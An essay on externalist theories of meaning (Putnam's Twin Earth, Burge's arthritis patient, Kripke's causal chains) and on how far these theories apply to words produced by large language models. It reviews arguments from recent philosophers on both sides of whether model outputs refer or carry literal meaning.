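# When language models should defer to experts on what a word means

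## How a community fixes the meaning of a word

Many words and phrases are community-fixed terms, meaning that the practice of a particular group settles their correct use. Doctors settle what counts as arthritis, and the regulars of an online forum settle what their running jokes are about. Outsiders can pick up the same words and get them wrong. Large language models often encounter these terms, and can rely on what they learned in training, look the term up, ask the user, or say that they do not know. Which of these a model should do depends in part on how much a speaker has to know about what a word covers in order to use it, a question that philosophers of language worked on for human speakers in the 1970s.

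People seem able to use a great many words while knowing very little about what they cover. Most adults can ask a doctor for antibiotics, but far fewer could say which medicines are antibiotics. In *A natural history museum visitor survey of perception, attitude and knowledge (PAK)*, Zichello, Gupta and colleagues (2021) asked visitors at a kiosk in the American Museum of Natural History in New York to pick the antibiotics from a list of five medicines, choosing as many as they liked. In 49% of 9,893 valid visits, the visitor picked only penicillin, which was the right answer. About 29% picked penicillin along with something else. Of all visitors, 28% picked aspirin and 24% picked the tranquilliser Valium. More than a quarter of the visitors were under 13, but their answers did not differ significantly from those of older visitors. People elsewhere make similar mistakes. According to *Antibiotics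 Knowledge, Attitudes and Behaviours among the Population Living in Cyprus*, 22.5% of respondents in the Republic of Cyprus thought paracetamol was an antibiotic, though only 3.6% did in the north of the island.

Suppose a visitor who picked aspirin goes home, takes one for a headache and says "I've taken an antibiotic." She has said something false. Nobody would defend her by saying that "antibiotic" covers aspirin when she uses it, and she would very likely take the remark back if a pharmacist corrected her. So her word stands for the drugs that pharmacists and doctors call antibiotics, whatever she believes about them. Philosophers call the relation between a word and the thing or kind of thing it stands for "reference". The puzzle is how her word can refer to the right drugs when her beliefs about them are wrong.

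### Elms, beeches and Twin Earth

Hilary Putnam's *The meaning of 'meaning'* (1975) is the classic statement of the puzzle. Putnam challenged a pair of assumptions that he found in most earlier theories of meaning. The first is that knowing the meaning of a word is just a matter of being in a certain psychological state, one that does not require anything to exist besides the speaker. The second is that a word's meaning determines its extension, the set of things the word is true of (the extension of "rabbit" is the set of rabbits). Together they imply that if two speakers are in exactly the same psychological state, their words must have the same extension. Putnam set out to describe two speakers for whom this fails.

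Putnam could not tell an elm from a beech, and he said he had the same concept of both, roughly that of a common deciduous tree. Yet when he said "elm" he referred to elms, and when he said "beech" he referred to beeches, just as anyone else does. The philosopher Matthew Mandelkern and the linguist Tal Linzen offer a simple check on this in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023). Suppose someone who shares Putnam's ignorance points at an elm and says "This is a beech." Listeners take the remark to be false. If her word "beech" referred to everything that fits her idea of a beech, the remark would be true, because the elm fits that idea.

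Putnam argued that no hidden difference in the speaker's mind separates the meanings of the two words. In his phrase, "'meanings' just ain't in the head". He imagined Twin Earth, a planet almost exactly like Earth, where a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of him lives. The only relevant difference is that Twin Earthians swap the two words, so they call beeches "elms". The duplicate has the same verbalised thoughts, sensations and dispositions as Putnam, but he means beeches when he says "elm", while Putnam means elms. No difference between their heads could account for this.

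The better-known Twin Earth story is about water. The liquid in Twin Earth's lakes looks and tastes like water and quenches thirst, but it is a different compound, whose long formula Putnam shortens to XYZ. In 1750, no chemist on either planet could have told the two liquids apart. Oscar, who lives on Earth, and his counterpart on Twin Earth share every belief about the stuff they call "water". Putnam held that their words already had different extensions, H₂O for Oscar and XYZ for his counterpart, although scientists on the two planets would have needed about fifty years to find this out.

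Putnam argues from how people teach the word "water" that it already excluded XYZ in 1750, before anyone could tell XYZ from H2O. Someone points to a glass and says "this liquid is water", meaning that water is whatever is the same liquid as this, and as most of what the people around her have called "water". (If the glass turns out to hold gin, she withdraws the explanation.) Finding out whether two samples are the same liquid may take any amount of investigation, and the investigators can get it wrong. An Englishman of 1750 who called XYZ "water" would therefore have been mistaken about the liquid, and the word's meaning did not narrow when chemists later learned to tell the two apart.

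Nobody in 1750 was an expert on the composition of water, and the difference between the two Oscars lay in the stuff in their lakes. In the tree example, though, some people can tell the trees apart. Putnam also gives an example in between, in which Twin Earth's "aluminum" pans are really molybdenum. Most cooks would never notice, but a metallurgist from Earth would spot it easily. Everyone can use the word because a few people can tell the metals apart. Putnam called this the division of linguistic labour, and gold is his main illustration. He compares a community to a factory in which some people have the job of wearing gold rings, some of selling them, and some of telling whether a thing is really gold. Everyone to whom gold matters has to learn the word, but they don't have to learn how to test for gold, because they can rely on the people who know how.

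Putnam conjectured that every linguistic community has at least some words that ordinary speakers rely on experts to apply. He did not think this was true of "chair", or of "water" before the rise of chemistry. Using a word that does depend on experts is more like running a steamship, which takes a crew, than using a hammer. The ordinary speaker knows only a stereotype, a standard description of typical features, which can contain very little. The stereotype of a tiger is enough to recognise most tigers, while that of molybdenum may be just that it is a metal.

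People do not seem to notice how much they rely on others to know what words mean. *Overestimation of knowledge about word meanings* (2014) reports four studies of the "misplaced meaning" effect, in which both adults and children overestimate how much they know about word meanings, young children most of all. The adults judged themselves accurately on another language task, so the effect was not general overconfidence. They were also well aware that outside knowledge was available, and the strength of the effect may be related to that awareness. If so, people may be crediting themselves with knowledge that actually belongs to experts such as metallurgists.

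### The patient with arthritis in his thigh

*Individualism and the mental* (Burge, 1979) describes a patient who knows a fair amount about arthritis, unlike Putnam's speakers, who know too little about elms to pick them out. The patient correctly believes that he has had arthritis for years, that it hurts more in his wrists and fingers than in his ankles, and that stiffening joints are a symptom. But he also believes that it has spread to his thigh. When he tells his doctor this, the doctor replies that it is impossible because arthritis is specifically an inflammation of the joints, a definition the patient could have found in any dictionary. The patient is surprised, gives up the belief, and asks what might be wrong with his thigh.

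He thinks he was wrong about arthritis, and does not protest that he had always used "arthritis" to mean some wider complaint of his own. He could only have been wrong about arthritis if that was what he was talking about.

Tyler Burge then asks the reader to imagine the same life in a different society. From birth up to the visit to the doctor, everything that happens to the patient's body is the same, and so are his pains and the words he hears and says. In this society, however, physicians, dictionary-makers and informed laymen also apply "arthritis" to various other rheumatoid ailments, including the one in his thigh. Burge concludes that this second patient probably has no beliefs about arthritis at all. The word does not mean arthritis in his community, he has no other word that does, and it is hard to see how he could have picked up the notion. When he says "I have arthritis in the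 thigh", he expresses a different belief, which is true. Since the two patients' bodies have the same history, the difference in what they think must come from the people around them.

Burge's argument goes further than Putnam's in two respects. First, it concerns what people think as well as what their words stand for. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language* calls this position social externalism, the view that the contents of attitudes such as beliefs depend essentially on the norms of a person's social environment. Second, Burge's example doesn't rely on a hidden difference between two liquids. Doctors could have drawn the line around "arthritis" somewhere else, and in Burge's second society they did, so "arthritis" is a purer case of a community-fixed term than "water".

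A critic can resist at the last step by saying that a man who thinks arthritis can occur in the thigh never had the notion of arthritis, only some vaguer notion of his own. The price is that he and his doctor were then talking past each other, and that the doctor did not really correct him. Most people who have corrected a friend's use of a word will find that hard to accept. (Whether speakers must also intend to defer to experts is a further matter, and Herman Cappelen and Max Deutsch argue in *Reference Without Deference* that neither Putnam nor Burge held that they must.)

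### Names passed from link to link

Saul Kripke's *Naming and Necessity*, lectures given at Princeton in 1970 and published as a book in 1980, attacks the theory that a proper name stands for whoever fits most of what the speaker believes about its bearer. Kripke's first objection is that speakers often believe too little to single out one person. The man in the street, if asked who Richard Feynman is, will say "a physicist or something". He is still talking about Feynman, even though that description doesn't distinguish Feynman from his colleague Murray Gell-Mann.

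Worse, the speaker's beliefs may fit somebody else. Many people know only one thing about the logician Kurt Gödel, that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Kripke imagines that an unknown man named Schmidt actually wrote the proof and that Gödel got hold of the manuscript. On the theory Kripke is attacking, anyone who knows Gödel only by the theorem has been talking about Schmidt all along. Kripke's answer was that "we simply are not". He also had a real example. Many people know of Giuseppe Peano only as the discoverer of certain axioms for the numbers, which, Kripke had heard, Richard Dedekind discovered first. When these people credit Peano with the axioms, they are expressing a false belief about Peano rather than a true one about Dedekind.

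A defender might instead propose a safer description, such as "the man to whom most people attribute the theorem". Kripke replied that a speaker who had picked up an old attribution that most people have since dropped would still be talking about the same man as before. He added that the description is circular when everybody relies on it. If each member of a community means by "Gödel" the man to whom the others attribute the theorem, no one has said who that man is.

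Kripke's own picture begins with what he called an initial baptism. Parents name a baby and talk about him to their friends, other people meet him, and the name spreads "from link to link as if by a chain". A later speaker refers to that person because a causal chain of uses, each learned from an earlier one, leads back to him. The speaker does not have to know the chain. Suppose he learned "Cicero" from Smith, who uses it for the Roman orator, but wrongly remembers learning it from Jones, who uses it for a German spy. The speaker still refers to the orator, because reference depends on the actual chain rather than on his memory of it.

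At each link, whoever receives the name must intend to use it with the same reference as the person he heard it from. Kripke's example of a failure is a man who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to his pet aardvark. The aardvark's name is still causally connected to the Emperor of the French, as is the owner's friends' use of it, but the connection is not of the right type. Kripke suspected that something similar had happened with "Santa Claus", which traces back to a historical saint whom children no longer mean when they use the name. He claimed to offer a better picture than the one he was attacking, but not a full theory.

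In this picture, a name can stand for someone even if everything the speaker believes about him is false. The same string of letters can also quickly acquire a new bearer if someone decides to use it for an aardvark, and nothing will alert a person who knows only the older use.

Putnam, Burge and Kripke support externalism, the view that what a word means depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head, such as the word's history and how others use it. The rival view, internalism, is that the speaker's own mental states, or the relations among the speaker's concepts, settle what a word means. "We're all externalists now," the philosopher Sarah Sawyer says in the New Statesman (2025). That may fairly describe the mood among philosophers, but not everyone who studies meaning talks this way. *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* presents evidence, from judgements of similarity and of features,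 that most of the people a speaker meets do not share her concept even for common nouns, and that people are relatively unaware of this. It treats the result as variation in the meanings of words. An externalist would say that people's ideas vary but the words still stand for the same things. Such data cannot decide between the two descriptions, since Putnam also expected people's ideas to differ.

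### Jargon, named techniques and slang

Community-fixed terms differ in who could put a mistaken speaker right, and on what grounds.

With jargon, trained experts can test what falls under the word. A metallurgist can test whether a ring is gold, a botanist can identify a tree from its leaf, and a doctor can find out whether a patient's trouble is in the joint. Whether the experts are right depends on more than their agreement with each other, so any one of them can be wrong about a case and a colleague can show it. Terms differ in how much their boundaries depend on nature and how much on the profession. The boundary of "gold" depends mostly on nature, while that of "arthritis" depends more on doctors, as Burge shows by imagining a second society where they also apply the word to ailments outside the joints.

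A named technique is a method known by a label that its inventors chose, usually in a paper or a post. For example, Bradley Efron introduced the statistician's "bootstrap" in 1979 as a way of estimating how uncertain a result is by drawing many new samples, with replacement, from the data already in hand. Nobody could work that out from the word. *Conceptual Engineering Should be Empirical* points out that labels vary in this respect, since a person who has never met the word "decagonal" can infer that a decagonal house has ten sides, whereas other labels are apt to cause false beliefs about what they name. For an opaque label like "bootstrap", the text that introduced it settles correct use, at least at first. This resembles Kripke's baptism, in the variant where a description fixes what the name refers to. Kripke's example is Neptune, which the astronomer Le Verrier may have named before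 anyone had seen it, as the planet responsible for certain disturbances in the orbits of others. Later speakers could use the name without knowing the description. Likewise, a student with muddled ideas about the bootstrap is still talking about Efron's method, but a reader with the paper in hand can correct the student's mistake.

In-jokes and slang have no experts, because there is no sample to test and often no founding text. Cappelen and Deutsch mention "woke", which some group of people managed to introduce, though nobody quite knows who they were and the mechanism is poorly understood. Mandelkern and Linzen concede that a single baptism is an idealisation, because the origins of a word's reference can be diffuse and complicated, and that philosophers use "speech community" in an idealised and rather underspecified sense. This does little harm for "gold", but it is a real difficulty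 for slang, because two groups may use the same word differently and neither has the standing to overrule the other. The only evidence of correct use is what a group's members say and what they let pass without correction. In many in-jokes, a group also deliberately gives an existing word or name a new use, as when someone names a pet aardvark "Napoleon", and an outsider who traces its older history will reach the wrong meaning.

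The boundaries between these kinds are not sharp, and terms move from one to another. The bootstrap now has its own textbooks and specialists, and many people who use it correctly have never read the 1979 paper.

### How a language model learns a word

A language model learns words from the contexts in which they occur. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) traces the idea to the linguist Zellig Harris, who suggested in the 1950s that one could infer a word's meaning from its surroundings. Another linguist, J. R. Firth, turned this into a slogan: "You shall know a word by the company it keeps."

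Engineers later turned this idea into arithmetic. They trained a small neural network to predict a word's neighbours from the word, or the word from its neighbours. As a by-product, the network assigned each word a vector, a list of numbers that can be treated as a position in space. Words that appear in similar contexts end up with vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure of this similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors u and v, which is u·v / (|u||v|) and is close to 1 when they point in nearly the same direction. The cosine is high for "age" and "epoch" and low for "coffee" and "epoch". Vector arithmetic also captures some relations between words. For example, taking the vector for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gives a vector near "queen". But each word had only one vector, whatever the sentence, so "bank" had the same vector whether it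 meant the side of a river or a place to keep money, and "bootstrap" would have had the same one whether it meant a statistical method or a loop on a boot.

Current models build on the Transformer, a 2017 design that removes this limitation. The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words; GPT-4 splits "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics". A mechanism called self-attention then lets the model weigh the other parts of the text as it processes each token, so what it computes for "bank" depends on the surrounding sentence and paragraph. In training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in passages from a huge collection of books, articles, websites and code, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve its predictions. The collection contains many definitions, but the model learns from them as it does from everything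 else, by predicting the next token.

How well a model can learn a community-fixed term in this way depends on how much of the community's writing was in its training data. "Arthritis" appears in a vast number of medical papers. A word that a forum uses as a private joke may appear with that meaning in only a dozen posts, among thousands of uses in its ordinary sense. A name coined for a technique after training ended does not appear at all.

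A model may have two other sources. One is the text in front of it, which includes the user's message, the conversation so far, and perhaps a paper the user has pasted in. Self-attention works over this text too, up to a maximum length, so a definition that appears there can affect how the model handles the word for the rest of the conversation without changing what it learned in training. The other is a search tool. The model writes a query, a search engine returns pages, and the surrounding software adds passages from them to the text in front of the model, which processes them like any other text. The results depend on the query and on who has written about the word. A search for "Napoleon" will return pages about the emperor, even if the user means an aardvark with that name, unless the query mentions the aardvark.

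## The view that a model's words mean what the community's words mean

If people can refer to elms while knowing almost nothing about them, perhaps a language model can too. A model trained only on text has never seen a tree, and some of what it produces about trees is wrong. On an externalist view, its word "elm" still refers to elms as long as the word has the right history.

### Ants, a text message and a model

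Mandelkern and Linzen make this case with a story about a picnic. Some ants wander through the sand and happen to leave a trail in the shape of the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Luke, who is taking a logic class, sends a text message with the same sentence. The ants have not said anything, and any meaning someone finds in their trail is supplied by the reader. Luke has said something false about Peano, because it was Gödel who proved incompleteness. His word "Peano" therefore refers to Peano.

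Suppose Luke had never heard of Peano until he read a one-sentence article that made the same mistake. His only substantive belief about Peano would then be false, and it would describe Gödel. Luke's word would still refer to Peano, because he got it from people whose use of it goes back to Peano. The ants' trail differs from Luke's word because it has no such history.

Suppose that a model's training text includes the article Luke read, and the model produces the same false sentence. A sceptic will group the model with the ants, on the grounds that it receives only form (marks in a certain order) and that form does not settle what the marks stand for. Mandelkern and Linzen agree about form, but they deny that training text is only form. People wrote it, and they used "Peano" to talk about Peano. The text has that history whether or not the model has any access to it. Luke has no access to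 it either, since he would trace the name to the wrong man. This comparison is the strongest part of the argument, because if reference required true beliefs about Peano, or an ability to tell him from Gödel, neither Luke nor the model could refer to him.

Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that the objection from form fails, but not that models' words refer. They think the real question is whether a model's use of "Peano" traces back to Peano through the right kind of causal chain, and they have no decisive answer. In favour, they point out that models' linguistic interactions appear ordinary. This is weak evidence, because a sceptic would expect the same of a good imitation.

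One possible obstacle is that members of a speech community have to draw certain inferences, such as from "this is an elm" to "this is a tree". Models should be able to do that, since connections between words are what they learn. Intention is a harder matter. Mandelkern and Linzen reject the idea that a speaker must intend her word to stand for whatever fits her beliefs, because Luke would then be referring to Gödel. They also reject the idea that she must think explicitly about her speech community, which many competent speakers never do. That leaves a lightweight intention, which involves some implicit representation of oneself as part of a speech community and an intention to use the word in line with its history there. Small children meet this condition and ants do not. Mandelkern and Linzen leave it open whether models do, and warn only against holding them to a higher standard than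 children. (Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that models cannot plausibly have the intentions that literal meaning requires.)

They end with the example of Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the world is a screen that displays text and sends messages in response to his brainwaves. He learns to use it well, and writes things like "Get me out of here!" and "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Most people would presumably accept that Izzy has joined their speech community and is referring to Peano. If so, being cut off from the world does not prevent reference. But Izzy is human, and presumably wants to get out and means to be understood, so his case does not help decide whether something without intentions could refer.

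### Whether training can replace an intention

Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* (2025), takes up the question that Mandelkern and Linzen leave open. He assumes that models have no mental states, and so no intentions, which makes his task harder. Kripke's requirement of an intention was meant to exclude cases like the aardvark named Napoleon. Koch separates the moment when a speaker learns a name from her later uses of it. People mostly use names automatically, so requiring a fresh intention each time would be too much, and it is enough that the speaker does not decide to use the name for something else. When she first learns the name, however, something has to tie her future use to other people's past use.

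Human speakers keep a word's shared meaning by intending to use it as their community does. Koch argues that a model's design keeps the meaning instead, because developers build models to apply words as they are applied in the training texts. A model trained this way does not decide to reuse an existing name for an aardvark, so it does not need an intention that rules this out. Koch adds that this is a contingent fact about current models, since someone could train a system to depart from human usage.

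He extends the argument from names to what philosophers call paradigm terms, which apply to whatever is of the same type as certain samples. These include "gold" and "pneumococcus", but also social terms such as "money" and "point guard". Much jargon is of this kind. Named techniques seem to fit as well, with the founding paper as the baptism. Slang is less certain, because it may be unclear which chain of uses a word belongs to.

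In *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning* (2025), Green thinks Koch claims more than he needs to. Green doubts that models apply words in "just the same way" as people, since models learn from statistics and cannot look at a beach ball and call it red. He thinks it is enough that models use words at all. The philosopher J. L. Austin used the term "phatic act" for the basic act of uttering words as part of a certain vocabulary and grammar. Green could utter the Swahili sentence "Mbwa anabweka" knowing only that it consists of a noun and a verb. It would still mean that the dog barks, and he might say something true without knowing what he had said. Dust that happened to settle in the same shape would not form words, because grammar had no part in producing the pattern. Grammar does affect what a model produces, so Green concludes that the output consists of real words with their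 usual meanings. His argument also covers words like "if" and "every", which nobody introduced by attaching them to an object.

Koch gives two answers in *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?* The first is that phatic acts require intentions too. Someone who coughs and happens to make a noise like "go" has not uttered the word. The second is that grammatical competence is too unspecific to connect a name with its bearer. If Koch makes up the name "Buguhajorishka" and, unknown to him, somebody has that name, he has not referred to that person, although his grammar is perfect.

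The second answer seems right, but Green could reply that a made-up string does not belong to any vocabulary that Koch has learned. The trouble is that a string belongs to a vocabulary only because people already use it, so the history of the word comes back in. The two accounts then agree about most terms. A word that a model learned from a community's writing has that community's meaning. If a model makes up a label that happens to match the name of a real technique, the match is an accident and the label does not refer to that technique. (*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* denies that models belong to human chains of communication, but the essay still allows their outputs to have meaning and truth-value, by way of the designers' intentions.)

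### The main source of the information

Kripke's account has trouble with names whose reference changes by accident. The philosopher Gareth Evans gives the example of "Madagascar", which once named part of the African mainland. European travellers misunderstood the name and used it for the island. None of them intended to change the reference, but today the name plainly refers to the island. Evans proposed that a name refers to the dominant causal source of the information speakers associate with it, meaning the thing most of that information comes from, even if the information isn't true of that thing. Most of what people now associate with "Madagascar" comes from the island, so the name refers to it.

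Cappelen and Dever build on this idea in *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), first published in 2021. They think that existing externalist theories include features that belong only to human communication, so they remove those features and keep the underlying pattern, a method they call anthropocentric abstraction. Their chapter on names, *Application* (2021), uses an imagined AI system called SmartCredit, whose neural network contains some information that does not apply to the person its output seems to be about. They doubt that the standard Kripkean theory works well here, and turn to mental files, which are stores of information that can be about a person because the information came from that person, even if some of it does not fit. In *Going Whole Hog* (2025), they go further and argue that language models are complete linguistic and cognitive agents.

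Koch applies their method to Evans's theory to show what it would imply for a language model. Evans thought of information as a set of belief-like states. Koch replaces these with stored data about which words tend to occur around a name. The model's word then refers to the dominant source of the information that the writers of the training text associated with it.

Evans's view can give a different result from Kripke's chains. Suppose most of the posts that mention a technique come from people who had confused it with another and were describing that other technique. On Kripke's view, the label still stands for the original technique, since nobody meant to change it, while on Evans's it may now stand for the other. The difference also matters for small communities. If a forum has its own use for a common word, most of the information a model associates with that word will come from people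 outside the forum, so by default the model's word will have the ordinary meaning.

*Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (Grindrod 2024) uses a distinction from Evans's later work between producers and consumers of a naming practice. Producers deal with the named thing directly and can add information about it. Consumers learn the name and some of the information from others, as everyone alive today does with "Aristotle". Grindrod argues that models are only consumers, which use names meaningfully but depend on people who have contact with the things named. This fits well with Putnam's division of linguistic labour, with the model in the position of a customer who buys a gold ring but cannot test whether it is gold.

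Consumers must still store some of the information, and Grindrod takes models' flexible answers to questions as evidence that they have. This evidence is convincing for "Aristotle", but less so for a term that appeared in a dozen forum posts. If training left almost no trace of those posts, the model may not count as a consumer of the forum's practice. Grindrod also accepts that a consumer with enough influence can change a practice, as when a respected historian spreads a falsehood about Aristotle, and that a model could in principle do the same.

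### Libraries, librarians and new names

On all these accounts, a model's words get their reference from people. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) examines how much this can explain. A library passes on what other people wrote, whereas a librarian has beliefs and can say something new. Some researchers, including the psychologist Alison Gopnik, regard models as a cultural technology like a library or printing press. Lederman and Mahowald call their version of this view bibliotechnism. It implies that a model's words have only derivative meaning, like the words on a photocopy. If a page blows into a faulty copier and gets copied by accident, "Shakespeare" on the copy still refers to the poet.

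Unlike copiers, though, which only repeat sentences, models write new ones. Lederman and Mahowald address this difference by considering two simpler programs. The first copies single words at random from a body of text. Each word refers, but the string as a whole means nothing, even if by luck it reads "Shakespeare was born in 1564". The second replaces the name in a real sentence with a different one, which might produce "Barack Obama was born in 1564". That sentence is false but meaningful, because both the name and the structure come from human text.

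They suggest that modern models also carry over the intelligibility of their training text. A model trained on gibberish would very likely produce gibberish. Grammar alone would not make its output intelligible, since "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail" is grammatical but makes no sense. So the library view can explain how new sentences have meaning.

New names are harder to explain on this view. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent an unrelated name for that person, and give true facts about them. It described "Marion Starlight", who wrote a pamphlet against the French monarchy, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety, and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, although it is unlikely that anyone in the training data used it for him. In a second test, a model would draw a new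 picture out of keyboard characters, name its parts, and use those names to describe it. No earlier text could have referred to those parts, because they did not exist yet.

Perhaps some human still gives the new name its reference. Lederman and Mahowald consider four candidates:

- The people who rate a model's answers during later training might do it, but models that skip this stage also seem to produce meaningful text.
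- The builders might do it through a general intention, in the way that a thermometer can report a temperature nobody has ever thought about. But the same model would then produce meaningful names if one team built it as a chatbot, and meaningless ones if another team built it to measure the probability of sentences.
- The user might do it, but a randomly generated prompt could happen to contain the same request, and the name would still seem to refer.
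- The reader might do it, which is an idea that Cappelen and Dever develop. Lederman and Mahowald find this the most promising of the four, but a reader can understand a sentence blown into the sand by the wind just as easily.

A simpler explanation is that the model intends "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre. According to interpretationism, a theory in the philosophy of mind, a system has beliefs and intentions if and only if attributing them to it explains its behaviour well. Anyone who gives this theory some credence should therefore count new names as some evidence that models have intentions, though someone who rejects the theory can ignore the argument.

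The difficulty is more serious for the library view than for externalism in general. Koch already allows that a model could introduce a name by giving a description, as Le Verrier may have done with Neptune. The difficulty also has little bearing on community-fixed terms, which have human users by definition. It would matter if people adopted a label that a model had coined, because the label's founding text would then be a model's output.

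### When the model gets a term wrong

Suppose a user asks about the bootstrap, and the model answers that the method draws its new samples without replacement. The bootstrap in fact draws with replacement, because full-sized samples drawn without it would just be the original data in a different order. On the externalist view, the model has made a false claim about Efron's method, and a statistician can correct it just as the doctor corrected Burge's patient. If "bootstrap" instead had a private sense, settled by whatever the model's training associated with the word, the answer might be true in that sense, and a statistician who objected would be changing the subject.

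By the same reasoning, a speaker can refer to something without knowing about it. Luke has only one false sentence about Peano, yet he still refers to him. A model may need even less. Koch points out that a chatbot could in principle pick up a name from a user's message and use it with the same reference, though only within that conversation, since most models do not train on what users type. Suppose a user mentions a technique that got its name only after the model's training ended, and the model guesses from the label how it works. The guess is a claim about a method that real people introduced. If it is wrong, it is false of that method, and it cannot be defended on the grounds that the model used the label in its own way.

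Green imagines training text in which "Aristotle" often refers to the philosopher and often to the Greek shipping magnate, so that the name is ambiguous in the model's output. A mention of the four causes or of Jackie Onassis will usually settle which man it refers to, but in some cases there may be no fact of the matter. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that models may belong to many speech communities at once, which could make their reference quite indeterminate. They add that the same is true of people on a smaller scale. Sometimes a model talks about the wrong thing. Suppose a user asks about a forum's running joke and the model explains the ordinary meaning of the word. Everything in the answer may be true, so correcting its facts would not help. The model would need to find out which community's use of the word the user had in mind.

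### What the chain leaves out

A causal chain can explain what a word stands for, but not how well a speaker will use it. Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, accepts the externalist argument but thinks it doesn't describe this skill fully enough. The history of the word "Paris" does not explain how a model treats it as the French capital in one conversation and as the town in Texas in another, and brings in the right facts each time.

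Rhee answers that a word comes with a referential profile, a structured set of descriptions, memories, inferences, social uses and habits of correction that lets speakers come to refer to the same thing. People build these profiles partly from perception and memory. A model has only the traces that human profiles have left in language, which training turns into numerical relations spread across the network. Researchers have found patterns of activity inside models that correspond to particular entities, and Rhee counts this as indirect evidence.

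Rhee also argues from the way people judge one another. Nobody can look into another speaker's mind to check what her word "electron" refers to, so people go by whether she can use the word, distinguish cases, answer questions, accept corrections and return to the topic later. This explains well how people tell that someone is referring to electrons, but it is less convincing as an account of what referring is. Luke can do very little of this with "Peano", yet he still refers to Peano. An externalist can therefore say that the chain determines what a word stands for, while the speaker's profile of abilities determines whether she is worth asking about it. A model's word for an obscure technique could have the right history and almost no profile. Its output would then be about the right technique, but much of it would probably be false.

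## The view that a model's words have no meaning of their own

A word's history can settle what it stands for only if it is clear which history the word has. English has two words spelled "bat", one for the flying mammal and one for the club used in cricket, and a model's training text contains plenty of both. When the model produces "bat", something must determine which of the two words it is using. For a human speaker, the obvious candidate is what she meant to say.

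Hattiangadi and Schoubye build their case on this point. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. An expression has a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces it has the right kinds of intentions and related attitudes.
2. Language models do not have them.
3. So the outputs of language models have no literal meaning.

According to this view, a model means nothing by its words, and the words have no meaning of their own either. If the view is right, a chatbot that produces "Arthritis is an inflammation of the joints" has said nothing true or false about arthritis.

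### Bats, boots and what the speaker had in mind

Sita, the speaker in most of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's examples, sees a piece of sports equipment stuck in a window, mistakes it for an animal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Her listeners can see what it is and naturally take her to mean the sports equipment. On that reading, she is right. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what she said is false. If so, her intention decided which word she used, despite the facts and her listeners' interpretation.

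Suppose instead that Sita only overheard the sentence and doesn't know which kind of bat the speaker meant. She can still report that someone said a bat was stuck in the window, and her word "bat" then means whatever the speaker meant by it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept this as deference, but they think such cases are rare, and here too the meaning comes from someone's intention.

Like ambiguous words, pronouns and adjectives such as "tall" seem to need a speaker's intention to settle what they mean. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", either woman could be wearing the glasses, and either could own them. If Malik is five years old and 130 cm tall, "Malik is quite tall" is true if the speaker is comparing him with other five-year-olds and false if she is comparing him with people in general.

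A critic might reply that a model could at least meaningfully use the many words that are neither ambiguous nor dependent on context. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that what even these words mean depends on which language the speaker is using, which they argue depends on the speaker's intention. Their example is "There is something in the boot." In Canadian English a boot is footwear, but in British English it can also be the storage space at the back of a car. The same goes for any string of letters, since it could belong to endlessly many possible languages with different conventions.

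But Sita can't mean just anything by a word. In Toronto, among Canadians, she cannot use "boot" for part of a car, because she has no reason to expect anyone to understand. The critic can argue that if the surroundings can rule out a meaning, perhaps they can also settle one, so that in a conversation about statistics "bootstrap" means the statistical method whatever the speaker has in mind. The sceptics' best answer is the first bat example, where the surroundings pointed to one meaning but Sita's intention still seemed to determine what the word meant.

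### Why a model would lack the intentions

Ordinary speakers do not consciously decide to follow a convention each time they speak, and small children use words without having the concept of a convention. Hattiangadi and Schoubye therefore require only implicit attitudes, which show in a speaker's behaviour even if she may be unable to put them into words. Sita has two concepts, one for each meaning of "bat". If a thought containing the animal concept leads her to say "A bat is stuck in the window", that is enough for her to have an implicit intention to talk about the animal.

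They give several reasons why a model lacks even this. Splitting text into tokens loses information about which pieces carry meaning. The token sequence for "bat" gets the same vector whichever bat the text is about. The same kind of network can learn from protein sequences or brain scans, and nothing in a language model's numbers marks them as language. Training rewards only predicting tokens, so if a model has any implicit intention, it is to predict the next token.

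They also compare how Sita and a model would answer someone who asks the way from Jackson Heights, in Queens, to New York University. Sita recalls that the F train goes to West 4th Street, which is near the university, and says so. According to Hattiangadi and Schoubye, a model has no memories of either place, only information about which tokens tend to occur together. It also chooses its tokens partly at random, so it may give inconsistent answers to the same question, whereas Sita would express the same belief however she worded her answer.

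### Deference and the many Muhammads

Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree with externalists that a person can refer to Peano while knowing almost nothing about him. Mandelkern and Linzen suggest that picking up a name from a community may be enough to refer with it, but Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny this. Kripke required the receiver of a name to intend to keep its reference, and someone who gives a name they have heard to a pet aardvark does not intend this. Deferring to other speakers also requires an intention, so it cannot replace one. Someone who learns "Peano" from a webpage forms a concept of Peano, and that concept explains her later uses of the name. If she then gave the name to a pet, she would need a second concept. On their account, a language model forms neither concept.

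Koch suggests that training can replace an intention. This works for the aardvark example, but less well for "bat", where there are two human usages to follow.

The proposal that a name refers to the dominant causal source of the information behind it has a similar problem. Millions of people are called Muhammad, but according to Hattiangadi and Schoubye, a model has just one vector for the name. If no single Muhammad is the dominant source of that vector, the name refers to nobody. If a famous boxer is the dominant source, a model that tells some other Muhammad his credit score is referring to the boxer. They add that most effects do not represent their causes.

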